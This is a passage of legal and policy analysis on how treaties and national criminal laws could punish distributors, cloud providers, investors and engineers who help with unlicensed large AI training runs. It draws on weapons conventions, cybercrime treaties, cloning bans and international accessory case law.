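When the UN Security Council considered Resolution 1540 in 2004, several governments objected that fifteen states were writing laws for everyone else. The Council still adopted it unanimously, partly because its permanent members all wanted to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. The United States or China could veto a similar resolution on AI. Companies in those two countries train most of the largest models, so a resolution aimed at private developers would restrict both countries' industries in a way that Resolution 1540 did not.

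### How many states have passed the laws

By August 2025, 185 states had filed the first report that Resolution 1540 asks for and eight had not, according to the United Nations' account of a Security Council meeting. The figure doesn't show how many states have passed a law, since a government can report that it has none.

The committee that oversees the resolution records each country's legislation in a table called a matrix. At the August meeting, South Korea's delegate urged the committee to consider whether the matrix template, last revised in 2017, was still adequate. UNODA's *1540er* (2026), a newsletter on the resolution, reports that the committee has begun updating the matrices for a comprehensive review in 2027 and invited governments to send new information by the end of May 2026. There will probably be no up-to-date worldwide count of laws under paragraph 2 until that review.

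The figures for chemical weapons are better. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the convention, counts laws each year. Its *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) records that 166 of the 193 members had reported passing legislation by 31 July 2025. Of these, 130 had laws covering all the basic measures, including prohibitions, penalties and application to citizens abroad, and 36 covered only some. The other 27 members had reported no legislation, 28 years after the convention entered into force.

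Progress has been slow. In 2013, 142 members had already reported legislation and 107 had covered all the basic measures. The numbers also depend on what governments choose to submit. Only 136 members answered the OPCW's request in 2025, and the OPCW generally kept the earlier entries for those that did not. Nine of the 27 members without reported legislation replied.

Chemical weapons are among the easiest subjects for a treaty, since almost every country has joined the ban and few governments would defend the weapons in public. An AI treaty would start with more disagreement. A distributor would need only one country with a chip market and no law against such sales to operate from, and the treaty's members could do little beyond complaining to that country's government.

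National laws could lag even further behind an AI treaty than they have behind the Chemical Weapons Convention. In November 2019, members agreed to add chemicals, including the Novichok nerve agents, to the convention's strictest list, and the change took effect in June 2020. Five years later, the OPCW had information that 82 members had adopted the change in their national law. Another 12 were working on it, and the remaining 99 had either not adopted it or not reported whether they had.

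A compute threshold would need revising far more often than a list of poisons. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Ho and colleagues estimated, the computation needed for a given level of performance would fall more than a hundredfold in five years. If half the members were still enforcing the old limit, a developer in one of those countries could lawfully train a model that would be a serious crime to train in countries that had updated theirs, and its suppliers would commit no offence at home. A drafter can reduce the delay by having each national law refer to the treaty's current limit instead of copying the number, though some constitutions make this difficult for a criminal offence.

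### Whether an investor "assists"

The Convention on Cluster Munitions bans bombs and shells that scatter smaller explosives over a wide area. The convention does not mention investment, and its members have argued for years about whether a bank in a member state assists production by investing in a company that makes these weapons.

Campaigners, led by the Cluster Munition Coalition, say that financing a producer counts as assistance. They argue that a factory needs capital as well as steel, so a bank that provides the capital has helped to produce whatever the factory makes. The treaty does not limit "assist" to a list of acts. On this view, it would also be odd if a member had to stop a small firm from selling fuses to a foreign manufacturer but could let a pension fund pay for the production line.

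Germany, Japan and Sweden have taken the opposite view, that the convention does not prohibit investment. States have explicitly banned financing when they wanted to, as in a 1999 treaty on terrorist funding and in Resolution 1540, but they did not do so in this convention. Also, someone who buys existing shares on a stock exchange pays another shareholder, and the company receives nothing. If that purchase counted as assistance, holding an index fund that includes the company would count too.

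Britain took a middle position. A minister told Parliament in December 2009 that pending legislation would make it illegal to fund the manufacture of cluster munitions directly. Indirect financing, such as a general loan to a company with many other products, would remain legal, and the government would encourage banks to adopt a voluntary code.

State practice favours the campaigners' view but does not settle the matter. At least eleven members have passed laws against some forms of investment. Belgium was the first, in 2007, and others include Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Spain and Switzerland. Dozens of other members have stated that they regard investment as prohibited assistance. Later practice can establish a treaty's meaning only if it shows that the members as a whole agree, and this practice does not. The countries that legislated may also have wanted to go further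 than the convention required. The safest conclusion is that financing the production itself is hard to defend as lawful, while the lawfulness of buying shares in a diversified company is still open to argument.

National laws on financing cluster munitions differ in ways that matter to an AI investor. New Zealand makes it an offence to provide or invest funds with the intention or knowledge that they will be used to develop or produce cluster munitions. Switzerland bans direct financing, but bans indirect financing only where the purpose is to get around that rule. Its penal clause exempts an investor who merely accepted the risk of breaking the ban. The Netherlands forbids financial firms to support companies that make, sell or distribute cluster munitions, except through index funds in which such companies have only a small weight. The Dutch rule is regulatory, so the penalty is an administrative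 fine.

The investor in the earlier example provided money eight months before the training run. Under a rule like New Zealand's, a prosecutor would have to show what he knew about the plan at that time, and he may have known only that the developer wanted to build good models. The Dutch approach avoids this question because it depends on which company received the money. But it works because there are few cluster-munition makers and researchers publish lists of them. A developer secretly planning an unlicensed run wouldn't appear on a list until somebody caught it.

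In 2017, states negotiating the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons again discussed proposals to ban financing by name, but the final text doesn't mention financing. Supporters of a broad reading say that "assist" already covered it, while opponents can say that the negotiators considered a ban and decided against it. A drafter who wants investors to be liable for AI training should use the word "finance" and say whether it includes buying shares.

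### Fighting alongside a state that uses the weapon

The duty not to assist has also caused trouble among military allies. The United States has joined neither the Mine Ban Convention nor the Convention on Cluster Munitions, but many of its allies have joined at least one. Their soldiers refuel American aircraft, share intelligence and serve in joint headquarters.

The Mine Ban Convention makes no exception for joint operations, so Australia declared when it ratified that taking part in them would not by itself be a breach. It interpreted "assist" as actual and direct physical participation in a forbidden activity, which would allow its soldiers to guard foreign troops laying mines. Canada, Britain and others also made declarations about joint operations. Campaigners replied that a soldier who protects a minelaying party has plainly helped to lay mines, and their reading fits the ordinary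 meaning of the word.

By 2008 the allies wanted an explicit rule on cooperation with non-member states. Article 21(3) of the Convention on Cluster Munitions allows members, their military personnel and their nationals to cooperate with such states even if those states might use the weapon, despite the bans in Article 1. Under Article 21(4), a member still may not use, produce or transfer cluster munitions itself, or expressly request their use when it has exclusive control over the choice of munition.

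Canada reads Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions as an exception to the ban on assisting. Its 2014 statute protects Canadian personnel who, during joint operations, direct or authorise activities that may involve an ally's use of cluster munitions. Norway and the International Committee of the Red Cross objected that Article 21 allows a member to take part in a joint operation but not to help with the forbidden part of it. When states adopted the convention, Iceland had similarly warned that the article did not entitle members to avoid their specific obligations.

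The text gives Canada some support. It bars members from requesting the weapon when they alone control the choice, which implies that other requests are sometimes allowed. This specific ban would have little purpose if members could never assist. But the article also obliges members to discourage others from using cluster munitions, and an officer who authorises a strike with them does the reverse. The disagreement still matters in practice. *Cluster Munition Monitor 2024*, an annual report by campaigners, described American cluster munitions moving to Ukraine through Germany, which is a member.

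An AI treaty that some major powers did not join would face the same pressure. Universities and companies in member states would have joint laboratories, shared data centres and seconded staff in non-member states. If the treaty included an exception like Article 21(3), which covers "nationals" as well as soldiers, an engineer from a member state might be free to work for a foreign developer whose training run would be a crime at home. Without an exception, governments might issue declarations like Australia's, each defining assistance differently.

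### Treaties that require a crime of supplying tools

Cybercrime treaties instead require a separate facilitation offence for making or selling certain tools with a specified intent.

The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, usually called the Budapest Convention, has been in force since 2004 and has about 80 parties, including the United States. Article 6 requires each party to punish the production, sale, import or distribution of a device or program "designed or adapted primarily" for offences such as breaking into a computer or intercepting private data. The supplier must act intentionally and "without right", and must intend that somebody use the tool for such an offence, but can be guilty before anyone has attacked a computer.

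The drafters knew that security firms need the same kinds of tools as criminals. A company testing a bank's defences, for example, may write a program that breaks passwords. According to the convention's official explanatory report, they debated at length which tools the article should cover. If it covered only tools made *exclusively* for crime, prosecutors could almost never prove their case, since a defendant can usually think of a lawful use. If it covered every tool a criminal might use, only the supplier's intention would distinguish crime from ordinary trade. The drafters chose "primarily" as a compromise and expected it to exclude most dual-use tools.

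The test of what the tool is for and the requirement of intent therefore both protect a supplier. Article 6(2) excludes liability where the purpose is not criminal, such as the authorised testing or protection of a computer system. Parties may opt out of much of the article, but they must still punish the sale or distribution of stolen passwords and similar access data.

When Germany implemented Article 6 in 2007, security specialists feared that the new offence made their daily work a crime, and some of them went to the Federal Constitutional Court. In 2009 the court dismissed their complaints as inadmissible because the offence did not put them at real risk. It held that the offence covers a program only if somebody developed or modified it with the intention of committing a crime and that intention shows outwardly, so a program is not covered just because it is suitable for crime.

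British law is stricter on suppliers than the treaty, which requires intent. Under section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, it is an offence to supply an article "believing that it is likely to be used" for certain computer crimes. A seller who does not want the product misused can still be guilty if he believes that somebody will probably misuse it. The treaty permits this because it sets only a minimum for national law. A software company operating in several countries therefore cannot assume that the treaty's intent requirement will protect it in all of them.

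Article 11 of the Budapest Convention requires parties to punish intentional aiding and abetting done "with intent that such offence be committed". The explanatory report gives the example of internet companies, whose services are needed to carry malicious code to its target. A company without criminal intent is not liable, and it has no duty to monitor traffic to avoid liability. Under an AI treaty with this wording, the cloud provider in the earlier example could similarly stay within the law without counting its customer's operations. The industry would welcome this, but it would also give providers a reason not to check what their customers were doing, unless national courts treated wilful blindness as intent. Courts more often treat it as knowledge, which would not satisfy Article 11.

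The UN Convention against Cybercrime has similar provisions. Article 11 repeats the Budapest offence of supplying tools almost word for word, including the protection for authorised testing. The General Assembly adopted the convention in December 2024, and more than 70 governments signed it after it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. It needs 40 ratifications to enter into force and seems to be well short of them, so it is not yet binding.

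The convention's rule on accessories is looser. Article 19 requires parties to punish intentional participation "in any capacity", such as that of an accomplice, assistant or instigator, but omits the phrase requiring intent that the offence be committed. A government could therefore comply by punishing a supplier who deliberately provided a service knowing what the customer would do with it. Security researchers and human-rights groups opposed the convention partly because they thought its protection for honest work depended too much on how each government wrote its law.

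### Wording for AI training

The chemical convention's phrase "any activity prohibited to a State Party" would fit AI training with little change. It attaches liability to helping with a forbidden act, so a drafter could define that act as an unlicensed training run above the threshold, without classifying the chips as weapons. The word "anyone" can also be kept, for the reasons that apply to countries outside a treaty.

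The phrase "in any way" is harder to use in an AI treaty than in a landmine treaty. A member state has no lawful reason to help anyone lay landmines, but almost everything that goes into a training run is also sold to lawful customers. A treaty that banned helping "in any way", with no mental element, could put a government in breach because a power station had supplied electricity to a data centre. The phrase would be acceptable if the treaty also required knowledge of the run and of its lack of a licence.

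Many ingredients of chemical weapons are dual-use goods that also go into ink, plastics or pesticides. The chemical convention therefore defines a chemical weapon to include toxic chemicals and their precursors, except where they are intended for permitted purposes and the types and quantities are consistent with those purposes. A small print shop that bought 50 tonnes of a nerve-agent precursor would struggle to show that the quantity was consistent with printing. The biological convention uses a similar test.

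The quantity ordered is weaker evidence of intended purpose for chips than for chemicals. A factory uses up its chemicals, so a large order implies a large output. Chips last for years, and a cluster that can exceed 10^26 operations on one model can instead be used for many smaller models or to answer customers' questions. A small cluster can also reach that limit if it runs for long enough. An AI treaty could copy the Chemical Weapons Convention's test of intended purpose, but it would have to rely on licences and records of use, whereas the convention relies partly on tonnage.

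The Budapest Convention's phrase "designed or adapted primarily" would exclude standard chips and rented servers, so it would not cover distributors and cloud providers who did business in the usual way. It suits suppliers of software that falsifies a chip's record of how much it has computed, or that splits one large run so that each data centre reports a lawful amount. Such software may have few honest buyers once the law requires accurate reporting. A treaty could require its members to punish the sale of this software even if no banned run took place, provided that it kept an exemption for engineers who test whether the reporting system can be fooled.

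## National crimes of helping weapons programmes and banned research

Britain, the United States, Germany and Switzerland have each made it a separate crime to help someone build nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. These laws implement the treaty duties not to assist. Their verbs differ, and the wording determines how remote a supplier can be from the weapon and still go to prison.

### The British and American offences

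A person commits an offence under section 50 of Britain's *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001* (2001) if he "aids, abets, counsels or procures, or incites" someone who is not a United Kingdom person to do a "relevant act" outside the country. *Part 6 Weapons of Mass Destruction*, which contains section 50, defines a relevant act as one that would break Britain's bans on biological, chemical or nuclear weapons if a UK person did it.

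The official *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 Explanatory Notes* (2001) give the maximum sentence as life imprisonment. They describe the offender more narrowly than the Act does, as a UK person outside the UK. The section begins with "a person", so it also covers anyone who gives the help from inside Britain.

UK persons include British nationals and companies incorporated in the UK. A British company's Irish subsidiary is not a UK person, so section 50 would not cover help that the subsidiary gave from Dublin. That gap would matter for cloud providers, which often sign contracts through foreign subsidiaries.

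Section 47 goes further for nuclear weapons. It punishes anyone who "participates in the development or production" of one, which includes any act that "facilitates" another person's ability to make one. The helper must know, or have "reason to believe", that his act has this effect. A supplier who never drew the obvious conclusion could therefore be guilty, and he too could face a life sentence. Section 49 gives a defence to someone who discovers that an object is a nuclear weapon and tries to tell the authorities as soon as practicable. An AI statute could similarly protect an engineer who learns during a training run that it is unlicensed.

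The United States has several overlapping offences. Section 175 of title 18 of the U.S. Code punishes anyone who "knowingly assists a foreign state or any organization" to develop or acquire biological weapons. Section 229 makes it a crime knowingly "to assist or induce, in any way," a breach of its ban on chemical weapons, wording taken almost directly from the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Section 832 applies to a person who "willfully participates in or knowingly provides material support or resources" to certain foreign programmes for weapons of mass destruction, according to OpenJurist's *18 USC 832*. The programme must belong to a "foreign terrorist power", which FindLaw's *18 U.S.C. § 832* defines as a designated terrorist organisation or a designated state sponsor of terrorism. An American who helped an undesignated country build a bomb would therefore have to be charged with a different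 offence.

Section 2339A is the most useful model for AI. It punishes providing "material support or resources" while knowing or intending that somebody will use them to prepare for or commit any of a long list of crimes, including the biological and chemical weapons offences. Support includes property "tangible or intangible", services, money, expert advice and personnel, who can include the accused. All four helpers in the earlier example gave support of this kind. The distributor supplied property, the cloud provider supplied a service, the investor supplied money, and the engineer counts as personnel. If Congress made unlicensed training a crime, it could add that crime to section 2339A with a one-line amendment, and helpers who knew about the training run would face up to 15 years in prison.

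The drawback of using section 2339A is that it is a terrorism offence. Many judges and jurors would find it absurd to treat a cloud salesman as a supporter of terrorism because of a customer's licensing breach. A separate offence with similar wording would avoid the label.

### The German and Swiss offences

Germany's War Weapons Control Act punishes anyone who builds a forbidden weapon, induces (*verleitet*) someone else to do so or promotes (*fördert*) the work. Parliament added these offences in 1990, after the discovery that German companies had helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant. Section 20, on biological and chemical weapons, carries two to 15 years' imprisonment. Section 19, on nuclear weapons, carries one to five years, or up to 15 if the accused made a regular business of it or seriously endangered German security or foreign relations. Section 19 does not apply to weapons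 that NATO members control or have commissioned.

The minimum sentences make these serious offences under German law. Attempting them is therefore always a crime, and so is agreeing with someone else to commit them.

Both sections also punish people who promote weapons work through *Leichtfertigkeit* (roughly, gross negligence). The maximum sentence is two years for nuclear weapons and three for the others. A supplier can be guilty without realising what the customer was doing, if the signs were obvious. If Germany applied this rule to AI training, a distributor that sold chips to a customer that had twice avoided questions about its cluster would face a serious risk of liability, whatever the distributor believed.

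Switzerland's War Material Act of 1996 uses much the same verbs and also punishes negligence, with up to one year in prison. This is harsher than the Swiss rule on financing cluster munitions.

| Offence | Help covered | Mental element | Maximum prison sentence | Reach abroad | Can a company be convicted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2001 Act, section 50 | Aiding, abetting, counselling, procuring or inciting a foreigner's weapons work abroad | As for an ordinary accessory | Life | UK nationals and companies anywhere | Yes |
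| UK, 2001 Act, section 47 | Any act that facilitates another's nuclear weapon | Knowledge or reason to believe | Life | UK nationals and companies anywhere | Yes |
| US, section 175 | Assisting a foreign state or any organisation with biological weapons | Knowledge | Life | Offences by or against US nationals | Yes |
| US, section 229 | Assisting or inducing chemical weapons work "in any way" | Knowledge | Any number of years; life or death penalty if someone dies | Offences by or against US nationals, or against US government property | Yes |
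| US, section 832(a) | Taking part in or supporting a terrorist power's weapons programme | Wilful participation or knowing support | 20 years | Yes, in express terms | Yes |
| US, section 2339A | Property, services, money or personnel for a listed crime | Knowledge or intention | 15 years; life if someone dies | No express rule | Yes |
| Germany, section 19 | Inducing or promoting nuclear weapons work | Intention; lower sentence for gross negligence | 5 years, or 15 in serious cases | Germans anywhere, if they endanger security or foreign relations | No, but it can face a regulatory fine |
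| Germany, section 20 | Inducing or promoting biological or chemical weapons work | Intention; lower sentence for gross negligence | 15 years | Germans anywhere | No, but it can face a regulatory fine |
| Switzerland, Articles 7 and 34 | Inducing or promoting nuclear, biological or chemical weapons work | Intention; lower sentence for negligence | 10 years | Swiss nationals and residents, if the act breaches a treaty binding Switzerland | Only if poor organisation makes it impossible to identify the individual |

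The countries differ most over when a company is guilty. In an American federal court, a company is generally guilty of a crime that an employee commits in the course of the job, if the employee acted at least partly for the company's benefit. A single account manager who knowingly rents servers to a weapons programme can therefore make the cloud provider guilty too. British law has traditionally required that somebody senior enough to represent the company's "directing mind" be guilty, which is hard to prove against a large firm where sales staff deal with customers.

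Companies cannot be convicted of crimes under German law. A court can still fine a company for its managers' crimes and confiscate the proceeds, which may harm the company as much as a conviction would.

### Why accessory law was not enough

All four countries already punished accessories before they passed these laws. But a person can be an accessory only to someone else's offence, and in a weapons case there may not be one.

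Suppose an engineer in London designs equipment for a foreign government's chemical weapons plant. The foreign officials who build the plant at home on their government's orders commit no offence under English law, so there is no offence for the engineer to aid under the 1861 Act. Section 50 closes this gap by making the engineer liable if building the plant would have been an offence had a UK person done it. Being unable to arrest the officials is a smaller problem, because a prosecutor can usually convict an accessory without convicting the principal.

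An AI ban would have the same gap whenever a developer trained its model in a country without a ban. A clause like section 50 would close the gap by making a domestic provider liable for knowingly helping with a training run that would have been a crime in the provider's own country.

The other difficulty is timing, because weapons programmes take years, many fail, and governments want to stop shipments before a weapon is built. Section 832 covers support for a "program", whether or not it ever produces anything. Section 2339A covers support for the *preparation* of a crime. Section 50 is weaker here because it mostly uses the verbs of accessory law, so a prosecutor probably has to prove that the foreigner did something forbidden, unless the charge is incitement. But "developing" a weapon is itself forbidden, and development starts long before a weapon exists.

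"Training" starts much later than "developing". A developer may spend a year buying chips, hiring staff and testing small models before the prohibited training run begins. If the statute banned only the run, prosecutors could not bring an ordinary accessory charge against the chip distributor until the developer had at least attempted it. A ban on developing the model would let prosecutors act earlier but leave suppliers less certain about when their customer had broken the law.

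A separate offence also lets the legislature choose the mental element and sentence for helping. A supplier who knows about a crime but does not care whether it succeeds may escape the American law on aiding and abetting, but he satisfies section 2339A. In Germany an aider must receive a reduced sentence, while a person who promotes weapons work faces the full sentencing range. The German offence would probably also cover the cloud provider who knew that a developer had miscounted its operations, because it refers only to the forbidden act.

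The drawback is that courts can convict people for help that led to nothing. Few would object when the help went to a nerve-gas plant. But help with AI training might be an ordinary sale to a customer who later dropped the plan, and a maximum sentence close to the developer's own would be hard to justify. Section 2339A's lower maximum is a better model for suppliers than the British life sentence.

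### The 20-year sentence in the superintelligence bill

Sanders and Casar compare the bill's 20-year maximum sentence with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but do not name the statute they mean. The main American offence of developing a nuclear weapon carries a much heavier penalty.

Section 2122 of title 42 of the US Code makes it unlawful for anyone, inside or outside the United States, to "knowingly participate in the development of" an atomic weapon. A separate provision sets a minimum of 25 years in prison, a maximum of life and a fine of up to $2 million. Both provisions are on GovInfo, the federal government's publishing site.

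The closest match for the 20-year sentence is section 832(a), which punishes helping a terrorist power's weapons programme. Section 831, on unlawful dealings in nuclear material, also generally allows up to 20 years if nobody dies or suffers serious injury. Neither is the basic crime of building a nuclear weapon. If the sponsors had section 832(a) in mind, they took a sentence that Congress wrote mainly for helpers and applied it to developers.

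Their comparison is roughly fair about seriousness but misleading about fault. Section 2122 requires knowledge, and section 832(a) requires wilful participation or knowing support, while the bill would reportedly punish recklessness.

The word "participate" in section 2122 also makes many helpers principals. An engineer who works on a bomb participates in developing it, so prosecutors need not charge him with aiding anyone. For those who help from further away, FindLaw's *42 U.S.C. § 2122* shows that American jurisdiction extends to anyone who aids or abets an offender already subject to it. The superintelligence bill could use the same word to remove the doubt about hired engineers.

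### *Bond* and very broad wording

In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court considered how far a law written for chemical warfare extends. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had fathered a child with her friend Myrlinda Haynes. She stole an arsenic compound from her employer, bought potassium dichromate on Amazon and spread the chemicals on Haynes's car door, mailbox and doorknob. Haynes noticed them nearly every time and suffered only a small burn on her thumb, which she rinsed with water. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with possessing and using a chemical weapon under section 229. She pleaded guilty, kept her right to appeal and received six years in prison.

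Chief Justice John Roberts held that section 229 did not apply to Bond, although its wording seemed to cover her. The section defines a toxic chemical as almost any chemical that can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals, and its exemption for peaceful purposes does not cover revenge. The US Constitution leaves most ordinary crime to the states, and Roberts wanted a clear sign from Congress before reading a statute as making local assaults federal crimes. He also thought that no ordinary speaker would call Bond's powders a chemical weapon. All nine justices agreed to overturn her conviction.

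Three justices disagreed strongly with the majority's reasoning. Justice Antonin Scalia, joined in this part of his opinion by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, thought the statute plainly covered what Bond did. He would have held it unconstitutional as applied to her. He complained that the majority had replaced a broad but clear rule with a vague one, because nobody could now tell how warlike a poisoning had to be for the statute to cover it. The majority has the stronger argument about what Congress was trying to do, but Scalia's complaint matters to anyone who needs to know whether a sale is legal before making it.

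An AI statute could produce similar cases. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the superintelligence bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive humans or modify their own functions. A student who trained a small model to bluff at poker would arguably have built a system that can deceive humans. A judge could follow *Bond* and decide that no ordinary speaker would call a poker program a precursor to superintelligence.

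*Bond* would help a large developer much less. Roberts relied heavily on the states' traditional responsibility for crimes like assault, and states have no long tradition of regulating training runs. A run of 10^25 operations is also expensive, uses equipment from several countries and is exactly the kind of activity Congress would have meant the statute to cover. Congress could probably justify the statute under its power to regulate interstate commerce, without relying on a treaty, so the constitutional question that troubled Scalia would seldom arise.

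Suppliers cannot count on *Bond* for protection either, because the Court did not interpret the phrase "assist or induce, in any way". Whoever sold Bond the potassium dichromate was safe because section 229 requires knowledge. If an AI statute combined "in any way" with recklessness, the supplier would lose that protection and have to rely on a judge to narrow the conduct element. Legislators can avoid this by limiting the offence to runs above a stated compute threshold and requiring that helpers know about the run.

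### Cloning bans

Weapons laws punish people for helping to build something designed to hurt others. Most AI developers expect their models to be useful, so a ban on training would be closer to a ban on research than to a weapons law. The nearest precedent is human reproductive cloning, which many countries made a crime before anyone had shown that it could be done.

France has the harshest of the three laws considered here. Since 2004 its penal code has punished any procedure that aims to bring about the birth of a child genetically identical to another person, living or dead. The maximum penalty is 30 years in prison and a fine of €7.5 million. The code classes this as a crime "against the human species", as it does eugenics.

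French law on reproductive cloning punishes many people besides the scientist. Under the general rule on accomplices, anyone who knowingly helps prepare or carry out a crime can be punished like the main offender, so a clinic that knowingly lent its operating theatre would face the same 30 years. People who join a group to prepare the crime face life imprisonment once somebody has taken a concrete step. A person who lets doctors take his cells in order to be cloned faces ten years, and advertising reproductive cloning carries up to three. A similar AI law could punish a blogger for urging people to train unlicensed models, but in the United States this would almost certainly violate the First Amendment.

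Britain chose a much narrower offence. In November 2001 the High Court ruled that the existing statute on embryo research did not cover cloned embryos, and Parliament passed the Human Reproductive Cloning Act within three weeks. The Act made it an offence, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman an embryo created "otherwise than by fertilisation". Parliament later replaced it with a broader ban, in force since 2009, on implanting any type of embryo that the law does not permit. The maximum sentence is the same. Neither version mentions helpers, because the 1861 Act covers them automatically.

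The British cloning offence begins at implantation. Scientists may create cloned embryos for research if they have a licence, and in 2004 the regulator gave one to a team in Newcastle. This approach works for cloning because a cloned embryo in a dish can't become a child unless somebody implants it. The EU takes a similar approach to forbidden AI systems, but a ban that begins with deployment would do little to address concerns that a model might cause harm during training or that thieves might copy it before release.

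Australia's 2002 Act made it a crime even to create a cloned human embryo, with a maximum of 15 years in prison. Amendments passed in 2006 relaxed the law by allowing scientists to create such embryos under licence, but implanting one still carries up to 15 years. It is no defence that the embryo did not or could not have survived. A legislature could similarly make an unlicensed training run a crime even if the resulting model turns out to be useless.

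Australia covers helpers through its federal Criminal Code, which treats a person who "aids, abets, counsels or procures" an offence as having committed it. The help must have had some effect, somebody must have committed the offence and the helper must have meant to assist. A company can be guilty too, including where its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the breach.

The United States has no federal cloning ban. The House of Representatives passed bills in 2001 and 2003 that would have punished anyone who knowingly performed human cloning, took part in an attempt, or shipped or received a cloned embryo. The Senate passed neither, partly because the bills would have banned cloning for medical research as well as for reproduction. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence could face the same problem if the ban also stops research that many legislators want to keep.

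Nobody appears to have been convicted of reproductive cloning in France, Britain or Australia, so the courts have never had to decide how much help with cloning is a crime. The absence of cloned babies is weak evidence that the criminal law works, because cloning a person would be difficult and would endanger the child, few people want it done, and most scientists would refuse. By contrast, training a more capable AI model can be worth billions of dollars, and many talented engineers are eager to do it.

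### He Jiankui and his collaborators

The best-known criminal case about forbidden work on human embryos comes from China. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to make them resistant to HIV. A third gene-edited child was born later. Chinese guidelines from 2003 prohibited implanting such embryos but set no criminal penalty, and China had no offence of editing the genes of a future child.

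Prosecutors instead charged He with illegal medical practice, the offence of treating patients without a doctor's qualification. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, then about $430,000. State media reported that he had also forged ethics documents and arranged for others to take blood tests in place of fathers with HIV.

The court convicted two of He Jiankui's collaborators of the same crime. Zhang Renli, who worked at a medical institution in Guangdong, received two years in prison and a fine of 1 million yuan. Qin Jinzhou received a suspended sentence of 18 months and a fine of 500,000 yuan. The court treated all three as participants in a joint offence and gave the collaborators lighter sentences than He Jiankui. Several American scientists had known about his plans beforehand, according to press reports, but they had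 not carried out any of the treatment and none of them faced charges.

The charge against He Jiankui depended on his lack of a medical licence, which was incidental to what alarmed people. His experiment would have been just as dangerous if he had been a licensed doctor, but prosecutors would have needed a different charge. Without a statute on AI training, prosecutors would be in a similar position. They might be able to charge a developer that had lied to a regulator or smuggled its chips, but a developer that had done neither would have committed no offence, and neither would its helpers.

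China closed a gap in its criminal law in March 2021 by making it a crime to implant a gene-edited or cloned embryo in a person, punishable by up to seven years in prison in the worst cases. The new offence applies whether or not the offender has medical qualifications, and it does not mention suppliers. A company that knowingly provided the gene-editing materials would come under China's general rules on joint crime, which require courts to reduce or waive the punishment of anyone who played only a secondary role.

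## How much help and how much knowledge courts require

General rules on accessories leave courts to decide how much a helper must have contributed and what he must have known or wanted. Almost every jurisdiction would treat a distributor as an accessory if it shipped chips because it wanted an unlicensed training run to happen, and none would if it had no idea about the run. Courts disagree about a distributor that knows exactly what its customer will do but charges the usual price and does not care how the run turns out.

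### Knowing help with a substantial effect

No international court could try that distributor, because training an AI model is not an international crime. But their judges have thought harder than most about people who supply wrongdoers from a distance, and a treaty drafter could borrow any of their tests.

The standard test comes from the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. In 1993, Anto Furundžija, a Bosnian Croat commander, interrogated a woman while another soldier raped her. In *Furundžija* (1998), the trial judges held that an aider must give practical help, encouragement or moral support that has a "substantial effect" on the crime, and must know that he is helping. He does not have to want the crime to happen. Nor does he have to know exactly which crime will be committed, if he is aware that one of several probably will be and one of them is. The prosecutor does not have to show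 that the crime would have failed without him.

Both suppliers in the running example would easily meet the first half of this test, because the run would have stayed under the limit without either of them. A firm that sold the developer a few replacement cables would have a much better argument that its help was too slight.

For about a year, the tribunal seemed to also require that help be "specifically directed" at the crimes. Momčilo Perišić, the Yugoslav army's chief of staff, had sent ammunition, fuel and officers to the Bosnian Serb army, which shelled Sarajevo and massacred prisoners at Srebrenica. Trial judges sentenced him to 27 years in prison. In February 2013 the appeals judges acquitted him by a majority, applying this requirement and holding that courts must examine it closely when the helper is far away. The Bosnian Serb army was fighting a war as well as committing atrocities,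 so sending it supplies did not necessarily mean directing help at the crimes.

Other judges soon rejected the specific direction requirement. In September 2013 the appeals judges of the Special Court for Sierra Leone upheld a 50-year sentence for Charles Taylor, the former president of Liberia, who had helped arm rebels notorious for mutilating civilians. They found no such requirement in customary international law, the part of international law that comes from state practice. In *Šainović* (January 2014), a different appeals panel at the Yugoslav tribunal agreed and rejected the *Perišić* reasoning. The tribunal still refused to reopen Perišić's acquittal.

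Governments arm allies that commit some crimes, and the *Perišić* judges reasonably worried that a test based on knowledge could make the minister who approves the shipments an accessory to all those crimes. But their solution would protect almost any supplier, because nearly every customer also does something lawful. The worry is smaller for AI training. A ban on large unlicensed runs would concern one identifiable event, and a supplier that knew about that event could hardly claim it was only supporting the developer's business in general.

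### The Rome Statute's two standards

The International Criminal Court applies its own treaty, the 1998 Rome Statute. Coco (2026) warns in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* that customary rules on accessories may not match the treaty's wording, and on aiding they do not. Article 25(3)(c) covers a person who helps "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. In *Bemba and others* (2016), a case about bribed witnesses, the court's judges applied this article and held that merely knowing that one's conduct will help is not enough, although the help need not be substantial.

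On a literal reading, the indifferent distributor escapes liability because its purpose was to get paid. Some scholars respond that anyone who hands over something knowing it will be used for a crime has the purpose of facilitating that crime, whatever they hope to earn. This reading makes "purpose" mean little more than "knowledge", and the court has not adopted it. The phrase comes from the Model Penal Code, an American model statute whose drafters chose "purpose" after long debate about this kind of seller.

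Article 25(3)(d) removes much of that protection. It covers anyone who intentionally contributes "in any other way" to a crime by a group with a common purpose, and knowing that the group intends to commit the crime is enough. In 2014 the court convicted Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, under this paragraph. He had helped supply weapons and ammunition to fighters who then massacred villagers at Bogoro, and he was sentenced to 12 years in prison.

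The judges in *Katanga* required a significant contribution. An earlier panel had explained that without some threshold, every grocer, landlord and utility company that dealt with a criminal group could be guilty. The distributor would meet this threshold because it supplied more than half of the computation.

A company's directors who decide together to carry out an illegal run are presumably a group with a common purpose. So if an AI treaty copied both paragraphs, an indifferent supplier would be liable under the second even though the first would not cover it. A drafter who wants to protect suppliers acting without criminal purpose has to leave out the second paragraph or limit it to armed groups and similar organizations.

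### American criminal cases about sellers

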